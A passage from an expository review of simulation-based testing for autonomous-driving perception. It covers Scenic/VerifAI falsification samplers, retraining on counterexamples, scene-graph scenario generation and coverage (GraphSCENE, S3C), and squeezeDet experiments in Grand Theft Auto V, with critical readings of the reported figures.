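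A Scenic program alone defines a fixed distribution, so its sampling does not adapt to earlier test results. For the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues extended the language with external parameters, whose values come from a VerifAI sampler. The sampler sets these values first, and Scenic then draws everything else as usual. For example, Scenic can draw the colours of two cars from realistic statistics while Bayesian optimisation sets the distance between them. According to Scenic's source documentation, the default sampler for external parameters is Halton, and one line of code switches a program to cross-entropy.

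### Many failures or different failures

Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers for finding diverse failures and active samplers for finding similar failures efficiently. Fifty close variants of one situation can help a tester understand why a detector fails there, but they may count as only one finding when the tester estimates how many separate defects the detector has.

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a sampler meant to combine the two strengths. Its name, the multi-armed bandit sampler, comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each bucket j receives the value

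Q = m + √((2 / T) · ln t)

where m is the share of draws from the bucket that failed, T is the number of those draws and t is the number of draws so far. The sampler picks the bucket with the highest Q. Suppose bucket A has produced 20 failures in 50 draws and bucket B none in 5. With t = 55, Q is about 0.80 for A and 1.27 for B, so the sampler tries B despite its record. If eight more draws from B also pass, A has the higher value again.

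In experiments by Viswanadha and colleagues, this sampler found slightly fewer failures than cross-entropy but more than Halton. Its points also covered the space better than cross-entropy's, though they show this only in a plot of the sampled points and do not measure it.

The researchers also let VerifAI run several simulators at once. With five processes and 30 minutes for each of seven traffic scenarios in CARLA, it completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many simulations. The larger samples narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability to 44–61% of its previous width. This is about as expected, since quadrupling the number of samples halves the width. A more precise failure rate does not show whether the failures are of different kinds, although the researchers liken halving the interval to doubling the coverage of the search space.

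A vehicle usually has to meet several requirements, some more important than others. A rulebook represents these priorities as a graph, with an arrow from "avoid collisions" to "obey traffic laws", for example. The bandit sampler stores the worst violations found so far according to the rulebook and samples more often from the buckets that produced them. Viswanadha and colleagues tested this at a junction with five other vehicles, where the ego vehicle had to stay at least 5 metres from each. The parallel search found a run that violated all five requirements when they were prioritised, but reached only four when they were not. The researchers also merged the five into a single requirement that was violated only if all five failed together. Cross-entropy sampling found no violations of it, because runs that broke three or four of the original requirements didn't count as progress and so couldn't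 guide the search. Chang, Xu and colleagues have since extended rulebooks to priorities that change during a run.

More recent work tries to keep near-copies from inflating the failure count. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of two failing scenes that differ only by a slight turn of a piece of luggage, and assesses diversity separately from the number of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) removes duplicates using a distance threshold calibrated on about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. It then groups the remaining failures by their sequence of events, such as braking and accelerating, because two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets can look distinct in the raw numbers.

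*SimFusion* (2026), which combines low-compute and detailed simulation, reports an average failure coverage of 94% and an average entropy of 0.45, where higher entropy means that failures are spread more evenly. Its method beat the others in most cases, but in an emergency-braking scenario with the driving software Autoware, a search guided by an approximate model of the system achieved higher entropy. Such figures depend on how researchers divide the space, so they are hard to compare between studies.

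A search that always moves towards lower scores can also miss failures in situations that look safe. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) classified the failures of eight autopilots and found that some occurred outside the most critical test cases. These failures were more common in end-to-end systems than in modular ones. Passive samplers have an advantage here because they do not use earlier scores to choose which scenes to test.

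### The orange car behind the cones

Dreossi and colleagues applied an active search to the scene in which a disabled car and traffic cones block the lane. The falsifier made small changes to a scene that Scenic had generated. It could vary the positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the disabled car, and the ego vehicle's cruising speed and reaction time. According to VerifAI's tutorial, the reaction time is that of a person who changes lanes after the network gives a warning.

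The search found a crash with an orange disabled car, but Dreossi and colleagues describe it differently in the two versions of their paper. In the preprint, the network missed the cones and the lane change began too late. In the published version, the network detected the orange car instead of the cones, and the lane change began too early and was only partly complete when the ego vehicle crashed. The published version is later and should take precedence. Dreossi and colleagues don't explain the timing in either version. One possible reason for the early lane change is that, if the network mistook the car for a cone, the car's size would make it look like a very close cone.

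According to both versions, the car's colour drew the network away from the cones. This weakness is plausible in a detector that has learned to associate cones with orange, and a tester might not have thought to try it. However, the code example in VerifAI's documentation limits the disabled car's colour to a range around orange that excludes white, blue and pure red. If the published experiment used the same limits, a person chose the general colour and the search chose the exact shade, the positions and the speed. A single crash also doesn't show that the colour was necessary for the failure. To check, a tester could repeat the run with a blue car and everything else unchanged, much as the TaxiNet researchers removed the shadows.

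### What error tables can explain

Each row of an error table is a counterexample and each column is a feature of the scene. A row in the 2018 paper by Dreossi and colleagues might contain a BMW, background number 27, a forest, a brightness of 1.1 and the car's position. The sampler sets some of these features directly. The tester adds others afterwards, such as the label "forest" for background 27, to make patterns easier to describe.

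VerifAI counts recurring combinations of features that have no order, such as car models and backgrounds. Among 500 counterexamples, a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. Dreossi and colleagues concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads, but the count is not enough to support this. Thirteen is under 3% of the failures, and judging whether the combination is unusually difficult also requires the number of similar images that passed. Testers can get this number from VerifAI's safe table if they choose to save the table.

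For ordered features, such as position and brightness, the toolkit uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points spreads most and gives each feature a weight in that direction. In the same 500 counterexamples, the first car's sideways position had a weight of 0.74, brightness 0.45 and contrast 0.44. The paper first says that a large weight marks a feature whose value hardly matters, because the network fails across the whole range, but then contradicts this by treating the large weights as evidence that the network is sensitive to those features. The first interpretation fits the method better, although a feature can also have a large weight because the sampler varied it more than the others.

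When there are few variables, a plot may be clearer than either analysis. In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues plotted the score against each variable for more than 4,000 runs, including those that passed. The score dropped sharply about 1,450 metres along the runway, and they traced the drop to a crossing with another runway, where the markings were obscured.

### Retraining on counterexamples

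Counterexamples come with correct labels, so an engineer can add them to the training data. Dreossi and colleagues tested this in 2018 with the squeezeDet network and their generator, which makes road pictures by pasting images together. After training on 1,500 random pictures, the network reached a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 98.4% on 750 others. The researchers then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods. They added half of each set to the original training data and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they trained a network with conventional augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures.

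| Pictures added to the training set | Gain in precision (points) | Gain in recall (points) | Time to find one counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 4.9 | 4.5 | – |
| Random counterexamples | 14.4 | 14.6 | 30 s |
| Random, with a minimum distance between them | 15.0 | 14.3 | 55 s |
| Halton counterexamples | 16.1 | 14.6 | 92 s |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 16.1 | 6.2 | not reported |

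The gains are averages over five test sets of counterexamples, which consist of pictures chosen because the original network did badly on them, so they are not evidence of an equal improvement on ordinary pictures. They do show that training on failures that resemble one another helps less with other kinds of failure. The network trained on cross-entropy counterexamples gained 21 points of recall on other pictures found by cross-entropy, but less than 4 on each of the other test sets. The network trained on Halton counterexamples gained at least 11 points on every set.

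Error tables can make the search for training pictures more efficient. Dreossi and colleagues found that a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat recurred most often among the failures, along with cluttered backgrounds such as an indoor car park. When they restricted the sampler to the patterns in the error table, 10,000 attempts produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for Halton. Retraining with 250 of these pictures worked about as well as retraining with 750 from the other methods. The Halton count is hard to reconcile with the table above, where Halton takes three times as long as random sampling to find one counterexample, and the paper does not explain the difference.

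To retrain TaxiNet, the researchers generated new training images from the same Scenic program they had used for testing, and kept the training set the same size. The share of runs that met the requirement rose from 55% to 82%, or 83% with Halton sampling. Another version, trained with extra images from the runway crossing and the start of the runway, reached 86%. With this version, the aircraft still tended to drift several metres off the centreline at the crossing, but it left the runway in 0.5% of runs, compared with 9.1% for the original network.

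An engineer can also repeat the cycle, searching for new failures of each retrained network. With random sampling, Dreossi and colleagues needed about 6 hours to collect the first set of counterexamples, 14 hours for the second and 26 for the third, and they abandoned the fourth after more than 50 hours. Precision on the original test pictures rose to as much as 99.7%, but the best precision on the first set of counterexamples fell from 86% after the second round of retraining to 84% after the third. The researchers treat the growing search time as an informal measure of confidence in the network. That confidence applies only to pictures from their generator, which supplied all the images for training, testing and search.

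## What do scene graphs add to generating and counting test scenes?

VerifAI searches a space that an engineer has defined, so the engineer decides which objects and relations the scenes contain. Software can use scene graphs to automate part of this work by extracting them from recorded traffic and building new scenes from them. It can also sort a large set of images by their graphs and count the kinds of scene in it.

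### From a graph to a simulated scene

Suppose a tester wants a cyclist to cross in front of the ego vehicle. A small scene graph for this has four nodes (the ego vehicle, a cyclist, a lane and a crossing) and four relations:

- the ego vehicle is in the lane
- the lane leads to the crossing
- the cyclist is on the crossing
- the cyclist is near the ego vehicle

Software has to turn these relations into coordinates, roughly as follows.

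1. It searches the map for a lane that leads to a crossing.
2. It places the cyclist on the crossing.
3. It places the ego vehicle in the lane, at a distance that counts as near. If "near" means 5 to 10 metres, any distance in that range will do.
4. It chooses everything else, such as the cyclist's direction and speed, the clothing, the car's model, the weather and the time of day.

The relations narrow the possible positions but seldom determine them exactly. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide can drive up to 85 centimetres to either side of the middle. The values in step 4 can be defaults, random draws or the outputs of a sampler like those in VerifAI.

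*SCEML* (Schütt, Braun and colleagues, 2021) turns a verbal description of a similar scene into numbers. The ego vehicle turns right at a junction and a bike crosses the street. The lane width can range from 2.5 to 3.5 metres, the ego vehicle's speed from 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second, and the bike's speed from 0.8 to 1.2. The researchers then pick 3.0, 1.3 and 1.0. In steps of 0.1, the ranges allow 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 combinations. The nodes of their graph are manoeuvres and conditions instead of objects, so the graph can also control timing, for example by starting the bike when the ego vehicle comes within a certain radius. Any variable without a value takes a default, and the software writes the result in OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for traffic scenarios.

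### How GraphSCENE builds scenes from recorded traffic

In the cyclist example, a person chose the relations. *GraphSCENE* (Panagiotaki, Pramatarov and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its relations from real traffic and predicts the rest with a neural network. The traffic data come from ROAD, a set of videos filmed from a car in Oxford and labelled with road users, their locations and their actions.

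The graphs can contain only the objects and relations listed in an ontology. It has six kinds of object besides the ego vehicle (pedestrians, cars, cyclists, motorbikes, buses and traffic lights) and ten kinds of place, including lanes, pavements, junctions and crossings. Road users can brake, turn or cross, among other actions, and the ego vehicle has a separate set of seven actions. Distance from the ego vehicle serves as a measure of danger and has three levels: "near collision" below 5 metres, "near" from 5 to 10, and "visible" beyond that. The distances come from a network that estimates relative depth, so the figures in metres are approximate.

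The training data come from short sequences:

1. The researchers keep every fifth frame of video recorded at 12 frames per second. Five of the remaining frames form a sequence of about 1.7 seconds.
2. They turn each frame into a graph, then merge the five graphs into one. Each object appears once, and each relation carries a number from 0 to 4 for its frame.
3. They label the merged graph with the ego vehicle's last action and with the most dangerous distance in any frame.
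4. They delete every relation between the ego vehicle and other objects. What remains is a "seed" graph, for example a cyclist on a crossing and a car in the oncoming lane.

This produced 6,771 merged graphs, 70% of which were used for training. To restore the deleted relations, the network starts from a seed graph to which the software has added every relation with the ego vehicle that the ontology permits, in all five frames. Most of these candidates are wrong, and the network estimates a probability for each one. It first combines information from neighbouring nodes, then works through the frames in order and updates the nodes between frames, so its estimates for later frames can depend on earlier ones.

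The training loss for a candidate with estimated probability ŷ is −log ŷ if the relation was in the recording and −log(1 − ŷ) if it was not. An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the relation was in the recording and 2.30 if it was not. Finally, when relations exclude each other, such as "moving towards" and "moving away", the software keeps only the most probable one.

To generate a test, a user requests a set of road users, an action for the ego vehicle and a level of danger. The software draws a matching seed from the database, adds the action and danger level, and has the network predict the missing relations. It then exports the scenario to the CARLA simulator through OpenSCENARIO. The danger level determines the starting distances, and the lane relations determine where each road user starts and finishes. Traffic keeps left in Oxford and right in CARLA, so the researchers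 mirror the layout.

### How well the predicted relations fit

Panagiotaki and colleagues compared their network with three alternatives. One was the language model GPT-4, which they gave the ontology, the seed graphs and an example answer, and asked for plausible relations. The other two were adapted versions of GRAN, a general graph-generating network, and CC-SGG, a network for unusual traffic scenes that does not model time. The table reports precision and recall for relations instead of boxes, treating the recording as the correct answer. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

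| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with an example | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.212 | 0.262 |
| Adapted GRAN | 0.647 | 0.752 | 0.663 | 0.704 |
| Adapted CC-SGG | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.729 | 0.510 |
| GraphSCENE | 0.706 | 0.777 | 0.623 | 0.859 |

GraphSCENE has the highest F1 because it misses few relations, but more than a third of the relations it predicts were not in the recording. CC-SGG predicts relations less readily and has higher precision and accuracy.

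A failed variant of GraphSCENE's network had a recall of 1.000 and a precision and accuracy of 0.380, which is what a method would score by accepting every candidate. About 38% of the candidates must therefore be correct, so a method that rejected all of them would have an accuracy of about 0.62. GPT-4's accuracy was lower than that, but it was given only one example, while the other methods trained on thousands of graphs. The gain from including time in the model is modest, since a version of the network without it reached an F1 of 0.675.

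In a second comparison, the researchers turned each method's graphs into sentences and scored their similarity to sentences from the recorded graphs. GraphSCENE averaged 0.765, GRAN 0.746 and CC-SGG 0.735. Both comparisons measure how closely a method reproduces the recorded scene. That is a reasonable check on plausibility, but a predicted relation that is absent from the recording can still be possible on a road, and a tester may want that variation.

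The last experiment ran the scenarios in CARLA with three of the simulator's own driving agents: normal, cautious and aggressive. Each agent drove 30 scenarios, ten for each danger level, and the researchers checked whether each run ended at the requested level. This happened in 60% to 80% of runs for "visible" and "near", and in 40% or 50% for "near collision". Each figure comes from ten runs, so a difference of 10 percentage points represents a single run.

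Panagiotaki and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the agents' perfect knowledge of where every vehicle and pedestrian is, which makes collisions easier to avoid. Because the agents already had this information, the experiment used no perception system. The results show that the software can turn graphs into working traffic scenarios, but not that these scenarios expose errors in a detector.

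The ontology keeps the scenes plausible but also restricts them. A user cannot request a lorry, a deer or a mattress on the road, because the ontology has no node for any of them. This restriction matters because the method is aimed at rare situations. To remove it, an engineer must add new types and find labelled examples from which the network can learn their relations.

### Other ways to obtain test scenes

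In its original form, CC-SGG changes the graph of an ordinary scene into a "corner case", an unusual situation that might cause trouble. The user controls the starting scene, and the network has learned what to change. According to Panagiotaki and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CC-SGG, the method relies on a small dataset from a simulator and does not capture how a scene develops over time. The network therefore learned what counts as unusual from situations that people built in a simulator, so it is harder to tell whether the results resemble real rare events.

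Meta-Sim (Kar et al., 2019) randomly samples scene graphs from a scene grammar, a set of rules such as "a road has lanes" and "a lane has cars". A network then adjusts properties such as the cars' positions until the rendered images are statistically similar to a collection of real ones. Meta-Sim2 also learns which rules to apply, and therefore how many cars to put in a lane. The engineer controls the grammar and the assets, and the real images determine how often each arrangement appears.

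Both projects checked their scenes by training a detector on the generated images and testing it on real road images. This relates more directly to real perception than GraphSCENE's comparison of graphs, but it only measures whether the images are useful for training. A generator that matches ordinary traffic will mostly produce ordinary traffic, so a tester looking for rare failures still needs to search for them or deliberately change the distribution.

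A third way to generate test scenes is to have a language model turn a written description into a scenario program, as in *David vs. Goliath*. ScenicNL, from 2024, turns written crash reports into Scenic programs. ChatScene, also from 2024, has a language model describe dangerous situations, then assembles Scenic programs from stored pieces of code and runs the programs in CARLA. The user controls the text, so it can describe a situation that is in no dataset. Panagiotaki and colleagues object that ChatScene depends on the user's prompts and is not grounded in real traffic. Crash reports provide some of that grounding, but they may leave out distances and speeds, which the model then has to invent.

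Checking such programs takes several steps, because Scenic only rejects programs that break its rules. A program that runs may still put the cyclist on the wrong side of the car. ChatScene evaluated its scenarios by their collision rates in simulation. These rates show whether a scenario is difficult, but a car that swerves for no reason would also cause collisions.

Scene graphs can help with the part of this check that concerns objects and relations. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (Woodlief, Toledo et al., 2025) describes CarlaSGG, a plugin that reads the true state of a CARLA simulation and outputs a scene graph for any frame. A tester could compare that graph with the original request and discard programs whose scenes don't match. This would catch the misplaced cyclist, however the scene was produced.

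### Counting classes of scenes

A generator can produce 46,000 images overnight, and most of them may show much the same thing. Coverage measures how many different kinds of scene a test set includes. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *S3C*, count them with scene graphs. The software extracts a graph from each image, removes details that do not matter for the count, and puts images with the same graph into one class. Two graphs are the same if they differ only in the names of their nodes, so a scene with "car 0" ahead of the ego vehicle belongs in the same class as one with "car 7" there. Let N be the number of classes that could occur. Then

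coverage = (number of classes in the test set) / N

N is hard to determine because nobody has a list of every possible traffic scene. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a dissertation that describes S3C in detail, makes the count manageable by including only the scenes relevant to one requirement. One example is about cars in the next lane to the left. With n possible distances, each either occupied by a car or empty, there are 2ⁿ arrangements. Excluding the one with no cars leaves 2ⁿ − 1.

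With three distances (close, middle and far), there are seven classes. Suppose a test set has 600 images with only a close car, 250 with only a far car, and 50 with both. Its coverage is three of the seven classes, or 43%. Adding 10,000 more images with only a close car wouldn't change that, but adding one with a car at the middle distance would raise it to 57%. The tester can also use the count to decide which scenes to generate next.

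Other methods divide scenes differently. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorts simulated drives with a tree, following each branch only when its logical formula holds, and counts the classes the drives reach. *PhysCov* (2023) uses the vehicle's sensor data and gives less weight to surroundings the vehicle could not physically reach in its current state.

### Do the classes predict failures?

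A coverage figure is useful only if unfamiliar classes are more likely to cause failures. To test this, Woodlief and colleagues drove a car through four CARLA towns, either with no other traffic or with as many vehicles as the town could hold (101 to 372). After filtering, they had 46,006 camera images, and they trained a neural network on 80% of them to copy the steering of CARLA's autopilot. They counted a failure when the network's steering angle differed from the autopilot's by more than 5 degrees. The network failed on 17 of the 36,809 training images and on 362 of the 9,197 test images.

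The researchers then asked how many of the test failures belonged to classes that were absent from the training images. They left out failures in classes where the network had also failed during training. Toledo gives these results for graphs with different amounts of detail:

| Contents of the graph | Classes | Images per class | Failures in classes absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 305 | 150.8 | 2.9% |
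| Objects and relations | 8,821 | 5.2 | 47% |
| Objects, relations and lanes | 9,532 | 4.8 | 38% |
| Objects and detailed road structure | 22,987 | 2.0 | 63% |

A list of objects is too coarse to separate the failures from the training images. Adding relations helps a great deal. PhysCov, adjusted to produce a similar number of classes, reached 35%. Adding lanes lowers the percentage only because of how it is calculated. The calculation excludes test failures that share a class with a training failure. More detailed graphs produce fewer of these matches, so the number of failures included rose from 215 to 263, while the number in unseen classes hardly changed, from 100 to 101.

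The percentages also need a baseline, because any very fine division puts many images into unseen classes. If every image had its own class, the figure would be 100%. Woodlief and colleagues therefore compared the graphs with random classes, and all the graphs that contain relations did better. Class sizes give another rough baseline. With objects, relations and lanes in the graph, 6,450 images (14% of the total) were alone in their class. If these were spread evenly between the training and test sets, at least 14% of the test images would be in unseen classes, whether or not the network failed on them. The figure for failures is 38%, well above this, so unfamiliar arrangements seem to be harder for the network.

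But the other 62% of these failures had graphs that were already in the training set. With the most detailed graphs, the share was still 37%. Exact distances, appearance or chance could explain these cases, and the experiment does not show which did.

The largest class, an empty single-lane road, contained a quarter of all the images, and the ten largest classes together contained 53%. Two thirds of the classes had only one image. So a tester could generate fewer empty roads without losing much variety.

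Toledo also used the graphs to look for what the failures had in common. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, isolated 68 of the 72 classes that had failures and were absent from training. One branch led to eight failures in which vehicles surrounded the ego vehicle, including a truck close by in the next lane to the right. But the tree needed 11 conditions on average to separate a failure from the training images, and with 484 features available, some combination is likely to fit by chance. The conditions suggest new scenes to test, which would show whether the arrangement causes the errors.

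### Graphs from real images

CarlaSGG can read the position of every car from the CARLA simulator. A photograph doesn't come with this information, so another neural network has to find the objects and estimate their relations. Ramdhan and colleagues use RoadScene2Vec for this when they search real driving videos for particular situations. They note that few ready-made alternatives exist, because the relations that matter depend on the task.

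According to Woodlief and colleagues, RoadScene2Vec misses or misidentifies some objects and assumes that every road has three lanes. It assigns everything in the left part of the image to the left lane, so on a two-lane road it can put a parked car in a lane that does not exist. Such errors can make coverage look higher or lower than it is. If the tool mistakes a bus for a truck in some images, it splits one class of scenes into two, which raises the count. If it misses a pedestrian, it puts the image in a class of scenes without pedestrians, and the test set appears to lack a scene that it contains. The tool is most likely to miss pedestrians who are hard to see, and these are often the ones a tester most needs.

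### What images with the same graph can hide

Two images of the cyclist on the crossing have the same graph, and count as one class, if the ego vehicle, lane, crossing and distance are the same. In one image, she might wear a yellow jacket under an overcast sky. In the other, she might wear dark clothes while the low sun shines straight into the camera. A detector could easily find her in the first image and miss her in the second.

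A test set reaches 100% coverage with a single image for each class, even if every image is overcast and none has glare. Adding a thousand images of the same crossing in different light does not change the figure. In the earlier notation, graph coverage therefore measures whether a test set contains a description s, but not how much of the visual variability in I(s), the set of real photographs that fit s, the generated images represent.

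One response is to add appearance to the graph. The definition that Woodlief and colleagues use already allows attributes on nodes and relations, such as the colour of a traffic light, and a tester could add the cyclist's clothing or a node for glare. The two images would then belong to different classes, and a test set without glare would no longer reach 100% coverage.

Adding detail to the graphs rapidly increases the number of classes. In the example with three distances in the left lane, each place was either empty or occupied, which gave 2³ − 1 = 7 classes. If the cars can have five colours, each place has six possible states, and the number rises to 6³ − 1 = 215. Three kinds of lighting raise it to 645. With five distances and ten colours, there are 11⁵ − 1 = 161,050 classes before lighting is included, compared with 31 without colours. In the S3C experiment, adding road structure had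 a similar effect. The most detailed graphs averaged 131 nodes, compared with 16 for the version with objects, relations and lanes, and left only two images per class. With graphs this detailed, a low coverage figure mainly reflects how finely the tester has divided the scenes, and the graphs become difficult for a person to read.

Attributes also have to be measured. A simulator can supply the jacket's colour because it used that value to draw the jacket, but for a real photograph a person or another network must judge both the colour and the amount of glare. The label "dark jacket" also still covers many different jackets.

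A tester can run fewer tests by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Five attributes with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair. This works well when one or two attributes cause the failure. When a failure requires three values at once, such as dark clothes, low sun and a wet road, the 16 tests may not include that combination.

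## What do simulated scenarios test well?

Once a program can produce scenes with chosen properties, an engineer can compare a detector's results under different conditions, train it on situations it handles badly, or trace a single error to its cause. Fremont and colleagues tried all three with the detector squeezeDet on scenes from Grand Theft Auto V.

### Clear noon and rainy midnight

The experiments started with general Scenic programs for scenes with one to four cars, requiring only that each car face within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic. They used 4,000 images from these programs to train the network and another 200 to test it. Two further test sets fixed the time and weather, one at noon in sunshine and the other at midnight in rain.

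| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any time and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Precision was 13 points lower on rainy nights than at sunny noon, but recall was only 1.5 points lower. The network still found nearly all the cars, but it drew more boxes that didn't match any car. Extra boxes can make a real vehicle brake needlessly, while missed cars can cause collisions.

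Fremont and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since their default settings make rain less likely than sunshine. The comparison doesn't show whether the rain or the darkness caused the errors, because both changed at once. Two more test sets, one of dry midnights and one of rainy noons, would separate the two effects.

### Overlapping cars

A detector can also struggle when one car partly hides another. The Scenic program for this case places the second car 4 to 10 metres beyond the first, as seen from the ego vehicle, and 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side. These distances control how much of the second car is hidden. For example, if the first car is 10 metres from the ego vehicle and the second is 7 metres beyond it and 2 metres to the side, the first hides about a quarter of the second's width (treating both as flat shapes 1.8 metres wide).

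For comparison, Fremont and colleagues used "Driving in the Matrix", images that other researchers had collected by letting the game's software drive and taking pictures at intervals. They trained squeezeDet on 5,000 of these images, then replaced a random 250 of them with pictures of overlapping cars and trained it again. The table gives the average and spread over eight training runs.

| Training images | Precision, Matrix test images | Recall, Matrix test images | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
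|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from Matrix | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 5% replaced | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points, with no real change on the Matrix test images. The runs varied a lot, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Average precision, which takes the detector's confidence scores into account, gives a clearer result, rising from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2 on overlapping cars.

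A second version of the experiment started with 1,000 training images from the general two-car program. Replacing 20% of them raised recall on overlapping cars from 82.1% to 89.7%, but precision only from 94.6% to 96.2%. The replacement images mainly reduced missed cars in this version, whereas they mainly reduced false boxes in the first. Raising the share from 20% to 30% added only 0.4 percentage points of recall.

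### One error, nine variations

The third experiment began with the image in which squeezeDet had detected one car as three. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs, each of which varied some properties of this scene and kept the others fixed, and generated 150 images from each program. If precision rises well above the original 33.3% when a property varies, that property's original value probably contributed to the error.

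| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Position and viewing angle, without limits | 67.5% |
| Position and heading, slightly | 62.8% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position close to the camera, and car model | 58.6% |
| Position close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position close to the camera, with the same viewing angle | 52.4% |
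| Background | 50.5% |

Recall was at least 98.6% throughout, so the network almost always found the car and its errors were extra boxes. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision most. Precision was 58.9% when only the car's position varied. It rose to 67.5% when the viewing angle varied too, and fell to 52.4% when the car was kept close. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed to the errors, but that the model mattered little when the car was close.

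The last part of that conclusion is weak. Among close cars, varying the car model raised precision by 5.5 points, nearly as much as the 6.5 points attributed to closeness. If precision on single images has a standard deviation of about 30 points, the difference between two sets of 150 images has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so either effect could be partly due to chance.

The background also seems to affect precision, although it is at the bottom of the table. With varied models and colours, precision was 80.3% against the original background but 61.3% across different ones. The original background probably didn't cause this error, but other backgrounds seem to cause new ones.

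To repair the network, the researchers replaced 400 of its 4,000 training images with pictures of single cars close to the camera. Precision on 400 general test images rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they also required a shallow viewing angle, precision reached only 84.0%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7%, presumably because the network overfitted to that one image. The researchers reported no spread for these figures, and in the overlapping-car experiment precision on ordinary images varied by 2 to 4 points between runs. The 1.1-point gain from the shallow-angle images may therefore be due to chance.

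All the training and test images in these experiments came from Grand Theft Auto V, so the gains were measured only on images from that game. Detectors trained on the Matrix images were already known to work fairly well on real photographs, but Fremont and colleagues did not test whether replacing 5% of those images also improves detection in real photographs.

### Why this is hard with photographs

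To find out whether the model of car in a real photograph caused a perception error, an engineer would have to park a different car in the same place, at the same angle, and photograph it before the light changed. Searching an archive for a matching picture would be easier, but two archive pictures differ in many ways at once.

Let s and s′ be descriptions that differ in one value. The rendered images R(s) and R(s′) then differ only because of that value, since the renderer fills in everything else in the same way. A photograph from I(s) and one from I(s′) also differ in whatever the descriptions leave out. Averaging over thousands of photographs removes some of these differences, but not those correlated with the value being compared. For example, if most lorries in an archive are on motorways and most cars are in towns, comparing lorries with cars also compares motorways with towns.

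*Descriptor* (2025) describes a dataset of questions about traffic images that was made in CARLA partly because the simulator allows this control. The software places a camera and an object such as a pedestrian, takes a picture, deletes the object and creates it again at another distance. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a similar set with distances from 5 to 50 metres and 500 images per class at each distance. This set excludes weather that would make the object too hard to see, so that poor visibility does not obscure the effect of distance.

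### Rules that describe failures

Choosing what to vary took Fremont and colleagues several rounds of guesses. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, automated part of this work:

1. A Scenic program generates 950 scenes, and Grand Theft Auto V renders them.
2. SqueezeDet, trained on 10,000 other images from the game, processes each one. An image counts as correct if its F1 score exceeds 0.8. For an image of one car, a single extra box lowers F1 to 0.67, so the image counts as incorrect.
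3. Software looks for patterns in the scene descriptions. One method builds a decision tree from all the images. Another, called anchors, starts from a single image and looks for a few conditions under which the result would almost always be the same.
4. The researchers add the resulting rule to the Scenic program. For rules about failures, they then generate 500 new images and count how many are incorrect.

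They also tried both methods with extra information about which parts of the network were active, which makes four variants. The table shows the best result for each scenario.

| Scenario | Correct images: overall → under the rule | Incorrect images: overall → under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car protruding from a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
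| Three cars merging, with the sun rising ahead | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

On the traffic island, the detector tended to fail when the car was one particular model and within 8.84 metres, and to succeed when the car was more than about 11 metres away. The failures at close range are surprising because a closer car is larger in the image, but they agree with the false boxes that Fremont and colleagues found around close cars. In the merging scenario, the failure rule includes times before 8 a.m., which is consistent with glare from the rising sun.

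Other rules are harder to use. The rule for failures in the last scenario specifies a model for each of three cars and three limits on their colours. An engineer could generate more images that fit this rule for retraining, but would learn little about why they are difficult.

The best results also make the method look more reliable than it is, because Kim and colleagues picked them from four variants after seeing the scores. In the last scenario, the other three variants produced failure rates of 9.9%, 17.6% and 37.5%, compared with 10.4% when no rule was used. Each scenario also kept the camera in one place. The success rule for the traffic island is a limit on the car's x coordinate, which corresponds to a distance only when the camera is in that position.

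The failure rule for the junction was the weakest, and the cause may be different. The game placed its own pedestrians near the camera, in addition to what the Scenic program specified, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The scene descriptions did not mention these pedestrians, so no rule could include them. For this reason, Kim and colleagues planned to move to a simulator such as CARLA.

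### Newer detectors and a hidden stop sign

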